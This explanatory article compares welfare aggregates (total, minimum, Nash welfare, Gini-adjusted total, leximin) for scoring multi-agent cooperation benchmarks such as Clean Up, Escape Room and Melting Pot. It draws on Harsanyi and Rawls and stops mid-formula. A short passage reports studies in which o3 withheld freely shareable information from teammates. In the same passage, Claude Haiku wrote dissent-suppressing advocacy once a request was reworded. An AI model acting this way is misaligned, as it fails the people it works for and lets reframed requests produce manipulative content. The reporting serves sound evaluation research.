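# Which welfare aggregate should score multi-agent cooperation benchmarks

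## How a cooperation benchmark turns many returns into one score

A cooperation benchmark tests how well artificial intelligence (AI) agents work together. It places several agents in a shared environment, often a simple video game or a text-based task, and records the reward each agent collects. One full run is an episode, and an agent's total reward over an episode is its return. Some agents are reinforcement learners, which begin by acting more or less at random and learn through trial and error to collect more reward. Others are large language models that receive the rules as text. A run with four agents yields four returns, and a welfare aggregate is a rule for turning them into one score, so that one set of agents can be ranked against another. The idea comes from welfare economics, where economists use such rules to compare distributions of well-being among people.

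In some environments the choice of rule hardly matters. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) sorts multi-agent situations by how far the agents' interests coincide. Under pure common interest, whatever raises one agent's payoff raises the others' too, so all sensible rules rank the outcomes the same way. Under pure conflict, one agent's gain is always another's loss, so the agents have nothing to achieve together. In a mixed-motive environment, the agents' interests partly agree and partly conflict. Most situations have at least some common interest. Dafoe and colleagues find it in the overwhelming majority of the 144 distinct games in which two players each choose between two actions and rank the four outcomes.

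If every agent does at least as well in one outcome as in another, and at least one does better, the first is a Pareto improvement and can be preferred without a formula. In mixed-motive settings, though, one agent is often better off and another worse off, so somebody has to decide how to weigh the gain against the loss. Endriss and Maudet, in *Welfare Engineering in Multiagent Systems*, suggest asking what principles you would accept before sending a software agent to negotiate on your behalf. Their answer depends on the application. For example, owners who have jointly paid for an earth observation satellite will want fair shares of it, while strangers trading over the internet owe each other much less.

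### Three games

Many cooperation benchmarks use sequential social dilemmas, games played over many steps in which each player is tempted to act selfishly, but selfish play leaves everyone worse off than cooperation. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) gives a formal test for these games, based on dividing the possible strategies into cooperating and defecting ones. An agent must get a higher return when everyone cooperates than when everyone defects or when it alone cooperates. Defecting must also bring a higher return than cooperating in at least one of two situations: when few others cooperate (the motive is fear of exploitation) or when many do (the motive is greed).

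Hughes and colleagues describe Clean Up, a game with five agents, an apple orchard and a river. An agent earns 1 for each apple it eats. Waste collects in the river and slows the growth of apples, which stops once waste covers 40 per cent of the river. An agent can clear waste with a cleaning beam, but it earns nothing for this and has to leave the orchard to do it. Each episode starts with the river too dirty for apples to grow, so no agent can eat until at least one of them cleans. The agents can also fine one another with a second beam, which takes 50 from the target and 1 from the agent that fires it.

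In Commons Harvest, agents cooperate by limiting how much they eat rather than by doing work. Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, built the game around apples that regrow only near other apples. In the settings of Hughes and colleagues, a spot with three or more apples nearby grows a new one with probability 0.05 per step. The probability is 0.005 with one apple nearby and zero with none. An agent that eats the last apples in a patch therefore destroys the patch for everyone until the episode ends.

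The two versions also differ in how agents can punish each other. In the original, a beam removes its target from play for 25 steps, so the target loses only the apples it would have eaten. Hughes and colleagues instead use the fine from Clean Up, which is subtracted directly from returns. Every hit lowers the group's total by 51 and can push an agent's return below zero, which causes problems for several of the scoring rules.

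Escape Room, from *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2020), is a simple game with a lever and a door. An agent that leaves through the door gains 10, but the door opens only while enough other agents hold the lever, and each of them loses 1. The best possible total is 9 with two agents and one needed at the lever, and 8 with three agents and two needed. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) uses a version in which at least half the agents must pull the lever. In a group of five, three lose 1 each and two gain 10 each, for a total of 17.

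### Five ways to score a list

Write $x_1, \dots, x_N$ for the returns of $N$ agents. The total is their sum:

$$T = \sum_i x_i$$

Researchers call the sum of all agents' returns the collective return or utilitarian welfare. Dividing this sum by the number of agents, $N$, gives the per-capita return, which ranks groups of equal size in the same order as the sum.

The minimum is the return of the worst-off agent, $\min_i x_i$. It is also called egalitarian welfare, or Rawlsian welfare after the philosopher John Rawls, who argued that people choosing a society's rules without knowing their own place in it would protect the worst-off.

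Nash welfare multiplies the agents' gains together and takes the $N$-th root, which makes it a geometric mean:

$$\Big(\prod_i (x_i - d_i)\Big)^{1/N}$$

Here $d_i$ is agent $i$'s reference point, the return from which its gain is measured, such as what it would get if the agents reached no agreement. If one agent gains nothing, the whole score is zero, however well the others do. The formula is meaningless if an agent falls below its reference point, so benchmarks need a way to handle that case. Mohamed and colleagues add a constant to every return (5 in Escape Room, 0 in the other two games), replace anything still negative with zero, add 1, take the geometric mean, and then subtract 1.

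The Gini coefficient measures inequality. It compares every agent with every other and scales the differences by the total:

$$G = \frac{\sum_i \sum_j |x_i - x_j|}{2N \sum_i x_i}$$

The Gini coefficient $G$ equals 0 when all returns are the same. When one of $N$ agents has everything, it equals $(N-1)/N$, which is 0.75 for four agents and approaches 1 as $N$ grows. Perolat and colleagues report $1 - G$ as a separate measure of equality. Multiplying this measure by the total return $T$ gives the Gini-adjusted total, $T(1-G)$. Two benchmarks use a similar product. *The AI Economist* (2020), a simulation of tax policy, multiplies income equality by productivity. In *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025) test how a language model hands out tasks to a community of smaller models, and multiply the equality of the task counts by the return on investment. They multiply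 the two so that an allocator cannot score well by pursuing one goal at the complete expense of the other.

$T(1-G)$ equals the total return minus $1/N$ times the sum of the gaps between every pair of agents' returns. In a group of four, this counts the poorest agent's return 1.75 times, the next poorest's 1.25 times, the next 0.75 times and the richest's 0.25 times. Because even the richest agent's weight is positive, giving that agent an extra apple still raises the score.

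The simplest envy-based measure is the gap between the highest and lowest returns, $\max_i x_i - \min_i x_i$, where lower is better. It defines envy as another agent's return minus one's own, so the gap is the largest envy in the group.

### One example, three winners

For example, three groups of four agents might play the same game. Group S could be playing Clean Up, with one agent cleaning while three eat. Group Q has a smaller harvest but divides it more evenly, and group R has the smallest harvest and divides it equally. The reference point for Nash welfare is zero.

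| Group | Returns | Total | Minimum | Nash welfare (geometric mean) | Gini-adjusted total | Largest gap (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | 50, 50, 50, 1 | **151** | 1 | 18.8 | **114.25** | 49 |
| Q | 30, 25, 20, 15 | 90 | 15 | **21.8** | 77.5 | 15 |
| R | 16, 16, 16, 16 | 64 | **16** | 16 | 64 | **0** |

No group is a Pareto improvement on another, so the ranking depends on the rule. The total and the Gini-adjusted total rank S first, Nash welfare ranks Q first, and the minimum and the largest gap both rank R first. The Gini adjustment takes 36.75 off S for its inequality, but S led Q by 61 before the adjustment. Small choices within a rule also matter. The formula of Mohamed and colleagues adds 1 to handle zeros, which nearly eliminates Q's lead, with Q scoring 21.8 and S 21.7.

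The minimum and the gap happen to agree on R, but they can disagree. Endriss and Maudet give an example with two agents, Bob and Mary, and two goods, a glass and a bottle of wine. If Bob holds the glass and Mary the wine, his utility is 3 and hers is 7. If they swap, his is 12 and hers is 5. The swap raises the minimum from 3 to 5 but widens the gap from 4 to 7.

The total, Nash welfare and the minimum look like unrelated ideas, but up to a division by $N$ they are members of one family, the power mean:

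$$M_p = \Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_i x_i^{\,p}\Big)^{1/p}$$

With exponent $p = 1$, the power mean is the ordinary average. It becomes the geometric mean as $p$ approaches 0 and the minimum as $p$ goes to minus infinity. In *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier*, Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2025) use this family to compare policies across the range of exponents. They note that for any fixed list, the value never falls as $p$ rises. Group S scores 1 under the minimum, 18.8 under the geometric mean and 37.75 under the average, while group R scores 16 under all three. Lowering the exponent therefore reduces an unequal group's score more than an equal group's.

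S leads for every $p$ from 1 down to about 0.11, Q leads from there down to about −21, and R leads below that. Nash welfare, at $p = 0$, is close to the border between S and Q. The minimum is much further out, at the limit $p \to -\infty$. A designer who only wants to give poorer agents extra weight could lower $p$ a long way and still prefer Q, whose worst-off agent is one point behind R's.

Kim and colleagues say that the power means are the only welfare functions that satisfy several standard axioms together, including monotonicity (raising a return never lowers the score), symmetry (swapping agents doesn't change the score) and independence of scale. The largest gap fails monotonicity because a gain for the richest agent makes it worse. The Gini-adjusted total satisfies all three but is not a power mean, because it violates a further condition that an agent with the same return in both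 groups should not affect which group ranks higher. Independence of scale does not cover multiplying only one agent's returns by a constant. According to *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022), doing so leaves the best policy under Nash welfare unchanged, which bears on whether the agents' units are comparable.

Kim and colleagues define the family only for positive returns. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (Wei, Ogura and colleagues, 2022) builds a weighted version of the formula into agents for Clean Up and Harvest, where fines produce negative rewards. It therefore computes the formula separately for the positive and negative parts, then subtracts.

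A benchmark that runs many episodes can either average each agent's returns over the episodes and score the averages, or score each episode and average the scores. Both methods give the same result for the total, but with the minimum, the choice can reverse which group scores higher. Suppose five agents in Escape Room take turns at the lever, so that over many episodes each averages 3.4. If the benchmark averages first, the minimum is 3.4. If it scores each episode separately, the minimum is −1 every time, because someone at the lever always gets −1. A group that never touches the lever gets 0, so it would then score higher than the group that takes turns. Kim and colleagues suggest scoring each run when the result of a single run is what matters, and averaging first when the agents will play repeatedly. Mohamed and colleagues average first, which lets them distinguish agents that take turns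 from agents stuck in fixed roles.

### Outcome, ability and willingness

All five rules use only the returns. The agent with a return of 1 in group S may have spent the episode cleaning so that the others could eat, or it may have been bad at finding apples. The returns are the same in both cases, so every score is too. A benchmark designer who says that a group "cooperates well" could mean that the outcome is good, that the agents can reach joint gains, or that they are willing to give up some of their own return to help one another.

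A welfare aggregate measures the outcome directly. That suits what Dafoe and colleagues call the planner perspective, which concerns the welfare of a whole population. A group's score is weaker evidence of how well a particular agent pursues its goals among others, which is the focus of their individual perspective.

The outcome is at best an indirect measure of ability. *Welfare Diplomacy* (2023), a benchmark based on the board game Diplomacy, defines cooperative capabilities as skills that help agents achieve the goals they share, and measures them by how much social welfare the agents attain. But a low score can also come from a conflict of interest that no skill would remove. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) illustrates this with two self-driving cars choosing between routes. The faster route is worth 6 and the slower one 2, with a penalty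 if both cars take the same road. The average would be 6 if each car could have its favourite result, but the best they can reach is 4, so two cars that average 4 have made no mistake. A fair test of ability should therefore compare the score with the best attainable one, though this still assumes that the agents were trying.

*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) tested that assumption by putting ten copies of the same language model in an environment where each agent needs pieces of information that others hold. The sender loses nothing by sharing a piece, and the instructions tell every agent to maximise the group's revenue. OpenAI's o3 completed 17 per cent of the tasks that perfect play would complete, and the weaker o3-mini completed 50 per cent. Yadav and colleagues then automated one side of the exchange at a time. When every request was answered automatically,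 o3 reached 95 per cent, so it could ask for information and finish tasks. When requests were sent automatically and the agents had to answer them, it reached 15 per cent. GPT-4.1-mini completed 6 per cent in the original setup and only 14 per cent when it received everything it asked for, so much of its problem was ability.

The separation is less clear for o3-mini. Its score fell from 50 per cent to 17 when the system took over the requests, even though its task had become easier and it had answered 95 per cent of the requests it received in normal play. The automatic requests seem to have changed its behaviour, so the 17 per cent is doubtful as a measure of willingness. The experiment is also an easy test because agents lost nothing by helping, whereas in Clean Up and Escape Room an agent has to give something up.

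Willingness can also depend on who is asking and how. Shah, Kartik and Karkar (2026), in *Capability Is Not Propensity*, asked seven language models to help one side in ten invented civic disputes, such as where to site a shelter, and had another model grade the answers. When the request was for a sharper version that gave the opposition less room, rather than for open advocacy, the score for preserving dissent fell by an average of 1.67 points on a five-point scale. Claude Haiku refused or redirected every overt request to fake a consensus and looked close to perfect on that test, but its score for preserving dissent dropped from 5.0 to 2.8 when it was asked for the sharper version.

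## The case for the total

The strongest argument for adding returns up is a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. It deals with lotteries, that is, sets of possible outcomes with a probability attached to each. Someone who maximises expected utility gives every outcome a number and prefers the lottery with the higher probability-weighted average. As Mongin (1994) states the theorem, every individual maximises expected utility, and so does the evaluator who ranks outcomes for the group. The evaluator must also be indifferent between two lotteries whenever every individual is. It follows that the evaluator's utility $W$ is a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities $u_i$, plus a constant:

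$$W = \sum_i a_i u_i + b$$

The indifference premise means that $W$ can depend only on the individuals' expected utilities, because two lotteries that match on those must get the same value. If a coin flip, fair or biased, chooses between two lotteries, each individual's expected utility is the average of its values for the two, weighted by the coin's probabilities. The evaluator's expected utility is averaged the same way. Since this holds for every such mixture, $W$ must be linear, that is, a weighted sum of the individuals' expected utilities. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) restates the theorem for reinforcement learning and adds that the weights cannot depend on the state of the environment or the agents' actions.

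Suppose two agents care only about their expected returns, and a coin toss decides which of them gets 10 and which gets 0. Each expects 5, so each is indifferent between the toss and a certain 5 for both. The total is 10 in every case. The minimum is 0 however the coin lands and 5 for the certain split, so an evaluator who uses the minimum prefers the split even though both agents are indifferent. Nash welfare also gives 0 for the toss and 5 for the split, and the Gini-adjusted total gives 5 and 10.

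A benchmark could avoid this by averaging the returns first and taking the minimum afterwards, which gives the toss a 5 as well. The toss then scores higher than either of its possible results, but nobody who maximises expected utility ranks a lottery above its best possible result. People who think a fair toss is better than handing the 10 to one agent should reject the premise about the evaluator, in which case the theorem does not apply to their view.

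### Does the theorem apply to a benchmark?

Harsanyi assumed a finite set of outcomes and an evaluator who can rank every lottery over them. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) points out that a reinforcement learning environment can have uncountably many histories, and that agents can only bring about the lotteries that some policy produces. Harsanyi's theorem can fail under those conditions, so the paper proves a separate version for policies.

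The result also depends on the parties agreeing about probabilities. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017) shows that a fixed weighted sum is the wrong objective for parties with different beliefs. This matters less for scoring than for negotiation, because a benchmark estimates every agent's expected return from the same recorded episodes.

A more familiar complaint is that the utilities in Harsanyi's theorems describe how people choose between lotteries and need not measure how well their lives go. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015) recount how the economist Amartya Sen dismissed the theorems as hardly relevant to social ethics. *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* discusses the complaint under the philosopher John Broome's name for it, "the standard objection". A benchmark designer can largely avoid it by not claiming that apples measure well-being. But the agents must still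 be maximising their returns, which is roughly true of a reinforcement learner with its own reward signal and much less certain for a language model that has only read the rules.

The largest gap is in the weights. If the evaluator only has to be indifferent when every individual is, a weight can be zero or negative. If the evaluator must also prefer whatever helps someone and harms nobody, all the weights can be positive, but they can still be unequal. Harsanyi had another argument for equality, which *Harsanyi's simple “proof” of utilitarianism* quotes. He argued that if you had an equal chance of ending up in anyone's place, your expected utility would be the plain average. A developer whose agent will land in a random slot of a game does face that equal chance, and the agent's expected return is the per-capita return. Even then, doubling the rewards in one slot has the same effect as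 doubling its weight, so equal weights mean little unless the units are comparable.

### Practical advantages

An extra apple raises the total by one, whoever eats it. The total needs no reference point, and it still works when returns are negative, as they can be in versions of Commons Harvest where agents fine one another. It also falls when agents overharvest, which is the failure that the harvesting games are about. When Perolat and colleagues trained agents in Commons Harvest, the agents became so quick at harvesting that they ended up with less than half as many apples as when they had moved at random. The total later recovered, but partly because the agents had learned to knock one another out of the game, which left fewer of them harvesting.

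The total is also easy to estimate. Its average over a few episodes may be too high or too low, but it isn't biased in either direction, whereas the minimum estimated from a few episodes tends to be too low. Suppose two agents each get 0 or 10 with equal probability, independently of each other, so that each has an expected return of 5. The estimated total is 10 on average, however many episodes there are. If a benchmark instead averages each agent's returns and takes the lower average, the result is 2.5 on average after one episode, 3.6 after four and 4.7 after 80. This happens even though the agents are identical, because the benchmark always uses the average of whichever agent was unluckier.

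### How Melting Pot scores agents

Melting Pot, a suite of multi-agent games from DeepMind, is the best-known benchmark that scores agents by adding returns, but it doesn't add up everyone's. Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, set out the procedure. A developer trains a population of agents in a game. For the test, the benchmark draws some players from that population (the focal agents) and fills the other places with background agents that the population has never met. It runs the game, averages the returns of the $m$ focal agents and leaves the background agents out:

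$$\bar R_{\text{focal}} = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i \in \text{focal}} x_i$$

Rewards differ greatly between games, so the benchmark then rescales this average. The worst result in a scenario becomes 0 and the best becomes 1:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\bar R_{\text{focal}} - R_{\text{worst}}}{R_{\text{best}} - R_{\text{worst}}}$$

A random agent usually marks one end of the scale, and an exploiter, which trains directly on the test scenario and pursues only its own return, marks the other. The final score averages over many scenarios. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) explains that the suite does not use the total return for all players because some of its games are purely competitive, and the total in those games is always zero.

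Rescaling never changes the order of agents within a scenario, but the rescaled scores can mislead. In the game Coins, the random agent's return is a large negative number, so every trained agent looks good by comparison. When Agapiou and colleagues watched the agents play, they found that none had learned to cooperate. In other scenarios the exploiter does no better than the random agent, so a weak result can define the top of the scale. In one Clean Up scenario from 2021, the best agents got 28.4 apples each and the exploiter got none, so 28.4 apples earned a score of 1, even though the exploiter got 722.6 in another Clean Up scenario.

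### What focal-only scoring rewards

The 2021 results show the effect of counting only the focal agents. The table gives average focal returns, before rescaling, for two versions of A3C, then a standard learning algorithm. The selfish version learned from its own reward, and the prosocial version learned from the group's average reward. In the Prisoner's Dilemma game, players collect "cooperate" or "defect" items and are rewarded according to what both players hold when they meet.

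| Scenario | Selfish | Prosocial | Exploiter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma: one focal agent joins seven that always cooperate | 30.9 | 5.7 | 55.7 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma: every player is a copy of one focal agent | 7.1 | 19.1 | none trained |
| Clean Up: three focal agents join four that mostly clean | 91.5 | 380.3 | 722.6 |
| Clean Up: three agents that never clean join four focal agents | 0.0 | 3.5 | 0.0 |

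Among seven cooperators, the selfish agent earns more than five times as much as the prosocial one. The random agent earns 1.9 there, so the rescaled scores are 0.54 for the selfish agent and 0.07 for the prosocial one. Leibo and colleagues intended this, as they describe the scenario as one where a rational visitor aims to exploit the cooperators. When every player is a copy of the same agent, the prosocial agent earns more. Melting Pot includes both kinds of test, and an agent that always defects loses points in the second. But an agent that can tell cooperators from copies of itself can do well in both.

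Living off others does not always lower the group's total. In the Clean Up scenario with four dedicated cleaners, the focal agents do best by eating instead of cleaning. Leibo and colleagues note that two cleaners are usually most efficient, so a score for all seven players would probably also favour focal agents who eat. In a standard prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, the victim of a defection loses more than the defector gains. A score for all players would include that loss, which the focal score omits.

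In *Melting Pot Contest*, their report on a 2023 contest, Trivedi, Khan and colleagues (2024) say they defined social welfare as the sum of all players' returns "for simplicity". But they ranked the teams only on focal agents' returns, and the top teams often left the background agents badly off. The winning entry was a set of hand-written rules, including some for telling focal agents from background ones. In one recorded game, two focal agents removed the only background agent and then shared the territory. Trivedi and colleagues concluded that several welfare measures would have guarded better against this.

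Focal-only scoring is still a weighted sum, with a weight of zero for every background agent. Harsanyi's theorem allows zero weights, but his equal-chance argument does not, since you might end up as one of the background agents. The contest is therefore better evidence against leaving players out than against summing. Still, counting everyone might not have been enough in the territory game, because removing one of three agents doesn't lower the total if the other two can claim as much land as all three.

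The contest scaled its scores so that the worst baseline agent from *Melting Pot 2.0* scored 0 and the best scored 1. Eight of the 23 teams in the final round scored above 1. In *Beyond the high score*, Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025) combined the scores with labels for the social skills each scenario required, and inferred a profile of abilities for each entry. The top entries had their clearest advantage in scenarios that required none of the labelled skills. A high score was therefore weak evidence of cooperation, even though it correctly recorded what the focal agents had earned.

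### Who gets the apples, and who cleans

The main objection to the total is that it ignores who gets what and who does the work. In Mohamed and colleagues' Clean Up experiments, the poorest agent in the group with the highest total got nothing, and that group's two poorest agents did 96 per cent of the cleaning.

One reply is that a group should produce as much as it can first and share afterwards. In the earlier example, groups S, Q and R have totals of 151, 90 and 64. If S divided its harvest equally, each agent would have 37.75, more than any agent in Q or R gets. On this view, a benchmark should not rank Q or R above S, because S's extra apples could make everyone better off.

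The reply depends on the agents being able to share. In Escape Room an agent can only wait, pull the lever or go to the door, so agents can't transfer returns to one another. Five agents can split the best total of 17 equally only by taking turns at the lever over many episodes. Mohamed and colleagues tried to bring this about by giving each agent a running record of everyone's estimated returns, which made further gains worth less to an agent that was already ahead. The agents shared the burden of pulling the lever, but their total fell to about a quarter of the best possible because they had no signal showing whose turn it was. Better coordination might close that gap. Until agents can coordinate that well, the equal division of 17 is hypothetical, and a group can get full marks on the total even if its lever-pullers never get anything back. Even where agents can transfer returns, doing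 so doesn't improve their score, because a transfer doesn't add to the total.

The other reply, which needs no transfers, is to apply diminishing value to each return before adding, so that a tenth apple counts for less than a first. With square roots, S still wins, at 22.2 against 18.8 for Q and 16 for R. With logarithms, Q wins, and the ranking is the same as under Nash welfare with a reference point of zero. The designer still adds the returns but now has to choose a curve, and the winner depends on which one they choose.

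The curve also weakens the support from Harsanyi's theorem, which justifies the curved sum only if the agents themselves value returns that way. Agents that maximise expected returns are indifferent between the coin toss for 10 and a certain 5 each, but the square roots add up to 3.2 for the toss and 4.5 for the certain split. The curved sum also doesn't show who did the work, except where the work reduces the worker's reward, as with pulling the lever but not cleaning the river.

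The −1 for pulling the lever in Escape Room also causes a problem, because neither a square root nor a logarithm works on a negative number. The designer has to add a constant to every return first, and the choice of constant can change which group scores higher. Suppose one group has fixed roles and a total of 17, while another shares a quarter of that total equally, at 0.85 each. If the designer adds 5 to each return and sums the logarithms, the group with fixed roles scores higher, by 9.6 to 8.8. If the designer adds 2, the equal group scores higher, by 5.2 to 5.0.

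## The case for the worst-off agent's return

If an agent in Clean Up only cleans and eats no apples, its work benefits only the others, and people who score groups by the minimum return would say that the others never cooperated with it. In one seven-agent group that Mohamed and colleagues trained, the two poorest agents did 86 per cent of the cleaning and got 5 per cent of the apples. The per-capita return was 279 apples and the minimum was 34. The minimum is the more useful measure of whether the benefits of cooperation reached everyone.

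The minimum can also distinguish between outcomes that have the same total. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), which tests AI safety risks with two-player games, includes the game of Chicken. Each player can give way or hold firm, and they crash if both hold firm. Suppose each player gets 3 if both give way, but if only one gives way, that player gets 1 and the other gets 5. The total is 6 in both cases, but the minimum is 3 in the first and 1 in the second. Such ties are common in the benchmark's versions of Chicken, and the minimum breaks them in favour of mutual cooperation.

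### Choosing without knowing your place

Rawls (1999) makes the philosophical argument for putting the worst-off first in *A Theory of Justice*. He imagines people choosing the rules of their society without knowing their own class, talents or aims. Nobody can expect more than an equal share, and nobody has a reason to accept less, so they begin with equality. They then consider inequalities that would leave everyone better off, for example because higher pay for some jobs raises output. Rawls assumes they don't envy one another, so they don't object to others having more as such, but whoever gains least can veto the change. They end up with the difference principle, which permits economic inequalities only if they bring the greatest benefit to the worst-off.

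Rawls also compares this choice to the maximin rule, which tells you to pick the option whose worst possible result is best. You would follow it if an enemy were going to assign your place in society. Rawls thinks it is usually a bad rule, and defends it only when you can't estimate the probabilities, you care little about gains above the minimum you can secure, and the other options could turn out in ways you could hardly accept.

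A benchmark doesn't meet Rawls's conditions for maximin very well. A developer whose agent will be randomly assigned to one of five slots knows that each has a one-in-five chance, and Harsanyi argued for the average in that situation. A reinforcement learner in Clean Up earns as much reward for its hundredth apple as for its first. The worst outcome is a low score in a game, whereas Rawls was worried about serious losses of liberty.

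But Rawls didn't want the difference principle to depend on maximin. In *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion* (1974), he called the principle of distribution and the rule for uncertain choices "two very different things". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Argument for the Difference Principle and the Four Stage Sequence*, he later accepted that maximin alone cannot justify the principle. The difficulty is a rival view that protects basic liberties and fair opportunities, guarantees everyone a decent minimum income, and then maximises average welfare. Even the worst position under that system is tolerable, so the third condition for using maximin fails.

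Rawls's main argument against this rival is that reciprocity requires the better-off to gain only in ways that also benefit the worst-off. This argument carries over to benchmarks more easily. Gibson (2021), writing about healthcare, takes the difference principle to concern what people can produce only by working together, which gives all of them some claim to it. The harvest in Clean Up is a joint product of this kind. Gibson also quotes Rawls's remark that we can ask for everyone's willing cooperation only on reasonable terms, and it is hard to describe the terms as reasonable for an agent that cleans and gets nothing in return.

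Following the rival view, a designer could require every agent to reach a set return and then rank the groups that pass by their total returns. This would protect the cleaner without giving its return absolute priority. Rawls objected that people would never stop arguing about how high the guaranteed minimum should be, and a benchmark designer would face the same argument about the required return.

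Rawls applied his principle to a society's major institutions and to what he called primary goods, such as income, wealth and positions of responsibility, not to anything like a list of game returns. His worst-off were a class of people, for example unskilled workers, and he assumed that they did their share of the work. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought that people who could work but refused to "must somehow support themselves". A benchmark scored by the minimum return has no such exception, so if one agent ignores the river and spends the episode in a corner, its return of zero becomes the group's score.

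### Breaking ties with leximin

Because the minimum depends on one agent, it can miss large gains for everyone else. Mohamed and colleagues trained another group of seven agents to value the others' rewards as well as their own. Five averaged between 401 and 568 apples, and the other two got none. A group that harvested nothing would also have a minimum of zero, so the two groups would tie, even though the first group's outcome is a Pareto improvement on the second's.

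Leximin fixes this fault. Moulin's *Cardinal Welfarism* defines it as a comparison of the lowest return in each group, then the second-lowest if those are equal, and so on until two returns differ. In the Clean Up example, the two lowest returns are zero in both groups, but the third-lowest is 401 in one and zero in the other, so the group that harvested apples ranks higher. Leximin uses only the order of the returns, not the size of the differences between them.

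Rawls mentioned a version of leximin but expected real societies to have little use for it. He thought whenever the better-off could gain a lot, there would be some way to help the worst-off too. Ties in the worst-off agent's return are more likely in a game where agents often finish with exactly zero.

Leximin still gives each poorer agent absolute priority over the richer ones. Gibson compares returns of 6, 6 and 2 with returns of 55, 5 and 2. The lowest returns are equal and the next-lowest are 6 and 5, so leximin ranks the first group higher, even though its total is 14 and the second group's is 62.

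Leximin also has a practical drawback in that it ranks outcomes but doesn't score them. Moulin points out that no function can represent this ranking with a single number. With two agents, any increase in the lower return, however small, must outweigh every possible increase in the higher one. Each value of the lower return would therefore need its own separate interval of scores, and the number line doesn't have room for that many intervals. If returns were whole numbers from 0 to 999, a designer could join them from lowest to highest into one long number. But the gaps between such numbers would mean very little, so averaging them over several games would make no sense.

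### Taking turns in Escape Room

In Escape Room, the minimum ranks doing nothing above the best joint outcome, and leximin doesn't fix this. When a group of five escapes in the best way, its total is 17, but its minimum is −1 because of the three agents at the lever. If all five do nothing, the total and the minimum are both 0. In the experiments of Mohamed and colleagues, groups that learned to escape reliably had the same 17 and −1, while three of the learning methods never escaped and scored 0 on both.

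A defender of the minimum could accept this ranking. The three agents at the lever would have been better off if nobody had played, so they would use the veto that Rawls describes if they had it. However, the ranking would stay the same if the door's reward were a million instead of 10. Rawls discusses a similar objection, that a billion dollars for the better-off could depend on a penny for the worst-off. He replies that the other principles of justice and the workings of the economy rule out such choices in a real society. But a single episode of Escape Room does present that choice, because the agents who leave can't compensate those at the lever.

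Agents who cannot all benefit in a single episode can all benefit over many episodes by taking turns. Rawls thought it a mistake to demand that every transaction be just when viewed in isolation. In Moulin's example, people share a fitness room with five radio stations, and each person likes only one. Whichever station is playing, somebody gets nothing, so the minimum at any moment is zero. Playing each station a fifth of the time gives everyone music they like for 20 per cent of the day, which is the highest minimum possible. Maximising the minimum requires this equal split even if one station has fifty fans and another has one, which seems hard on the fifty.

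A benchmark can credit turn-taking by averaging each agent's returns over many episodes before taking the minimum. In the two-agent version of Escape Room, whoever pulls the lever gets −1 and the other agent gets 10.

| Group | Agent 1's average | Agent 2's average | Average first, then take the minimum | Take the minimum in each episode, then average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same agent always pulls | −1 | 10 | −1 | −1 |
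| The agents alternate | 4.5 | 4.5 | **4.5** | −1 |
| Nobody pulls | 0 | 0 | 0 | **0** |

Averaging each agent's return across episodes before taking the minimum ranks the alternating pair first. This never gives a lower score than taking the minimum in each episode and then averaging, because the lowest return in an episode can't be higher than any particular agent's return. It doesn't help the pair with fixed roles, which still ranks below a pair that does nothing. A defender of the minimum would want that result, since one agent in the fixed-role pair loses a point every time and never gets anything back.

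Averaging returns before finding the worst-off agent only makes sense if the same agents keep meeting, because otherwise they can't repay favours. The benchmark also has to keep track of which agent is which. Suppose it shuffles two copies of an agent between slots, and the agent always pulls the lever in slot 1 and always leaves in slot 2. Each copy would average about 4.5, but only because the benchmark had rotated them.

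The ledger of past returns that Mohamed and colleagues gave their agents led them to share the lever. With five agents, the total return fell by about a quarter, from 17 to 13.08, but the lowest return rose from −1, which is worse than doing nothing, to +1.27, which is better. The ledger therefore made the group worse off as measured by the total but better off as measured by the minimum.

The agents shared the work without taking orderly turns. Each pulled the lever on the first step about 35 per cent of the time, apparently without coordinating. If five agents choose independently at that rate, exactly three pull in 18 per cent of episodes, which matches the observed rate. With fewer than three the door stays shut, and with more than three at least one agent gives up reward for an unnecessary pull. A second learning method with the same ledger had a slightly higher total of about 13.5,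 but its lowest return was 0.11. The worst-off agent therefore did much better under the first method, even though the two totals were almost the same.

However, a high minimum doesn't always come from cooperation. In Commons Harvest, the highest minimum in the study was 31.2 apples, in a group of agents whose training took no account of the others. That group harvested 302 apples in total. The group with the highest total harvested 744 apples but had a minimum of 3.2. The minimum correctly reflects that the poorest agent was better off in the first group, but it isn't evidence that the agents in that group were more willing to cooperate.

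### Why the minimum is noisy

With only a few episodes, the estimated minimum tends to be too low, and the error grows with the number of agents. The table extends the earlier example, in which each agent gets 0 or 10 with equal probability, to larger groups. It shows the average result when a benchmark averages each agent's returns and then takes the lowest average.

| Number of agents | After 1 episode | After 4 episodes | After 80 episodes |
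|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.50 | 3.63 | 4.69 |
| 5 | 0.31 | 2.20 | 4.35 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 1.37 | 4.14 |

The correct answer is 5 in every cell. With ten agents there are more chances for one of them to be very unlucky, so the estimate falls further short. When agents are equally good and the number of episodes $n$ is large, the expected estimate is roughly

$$\mu - c_N \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}$$

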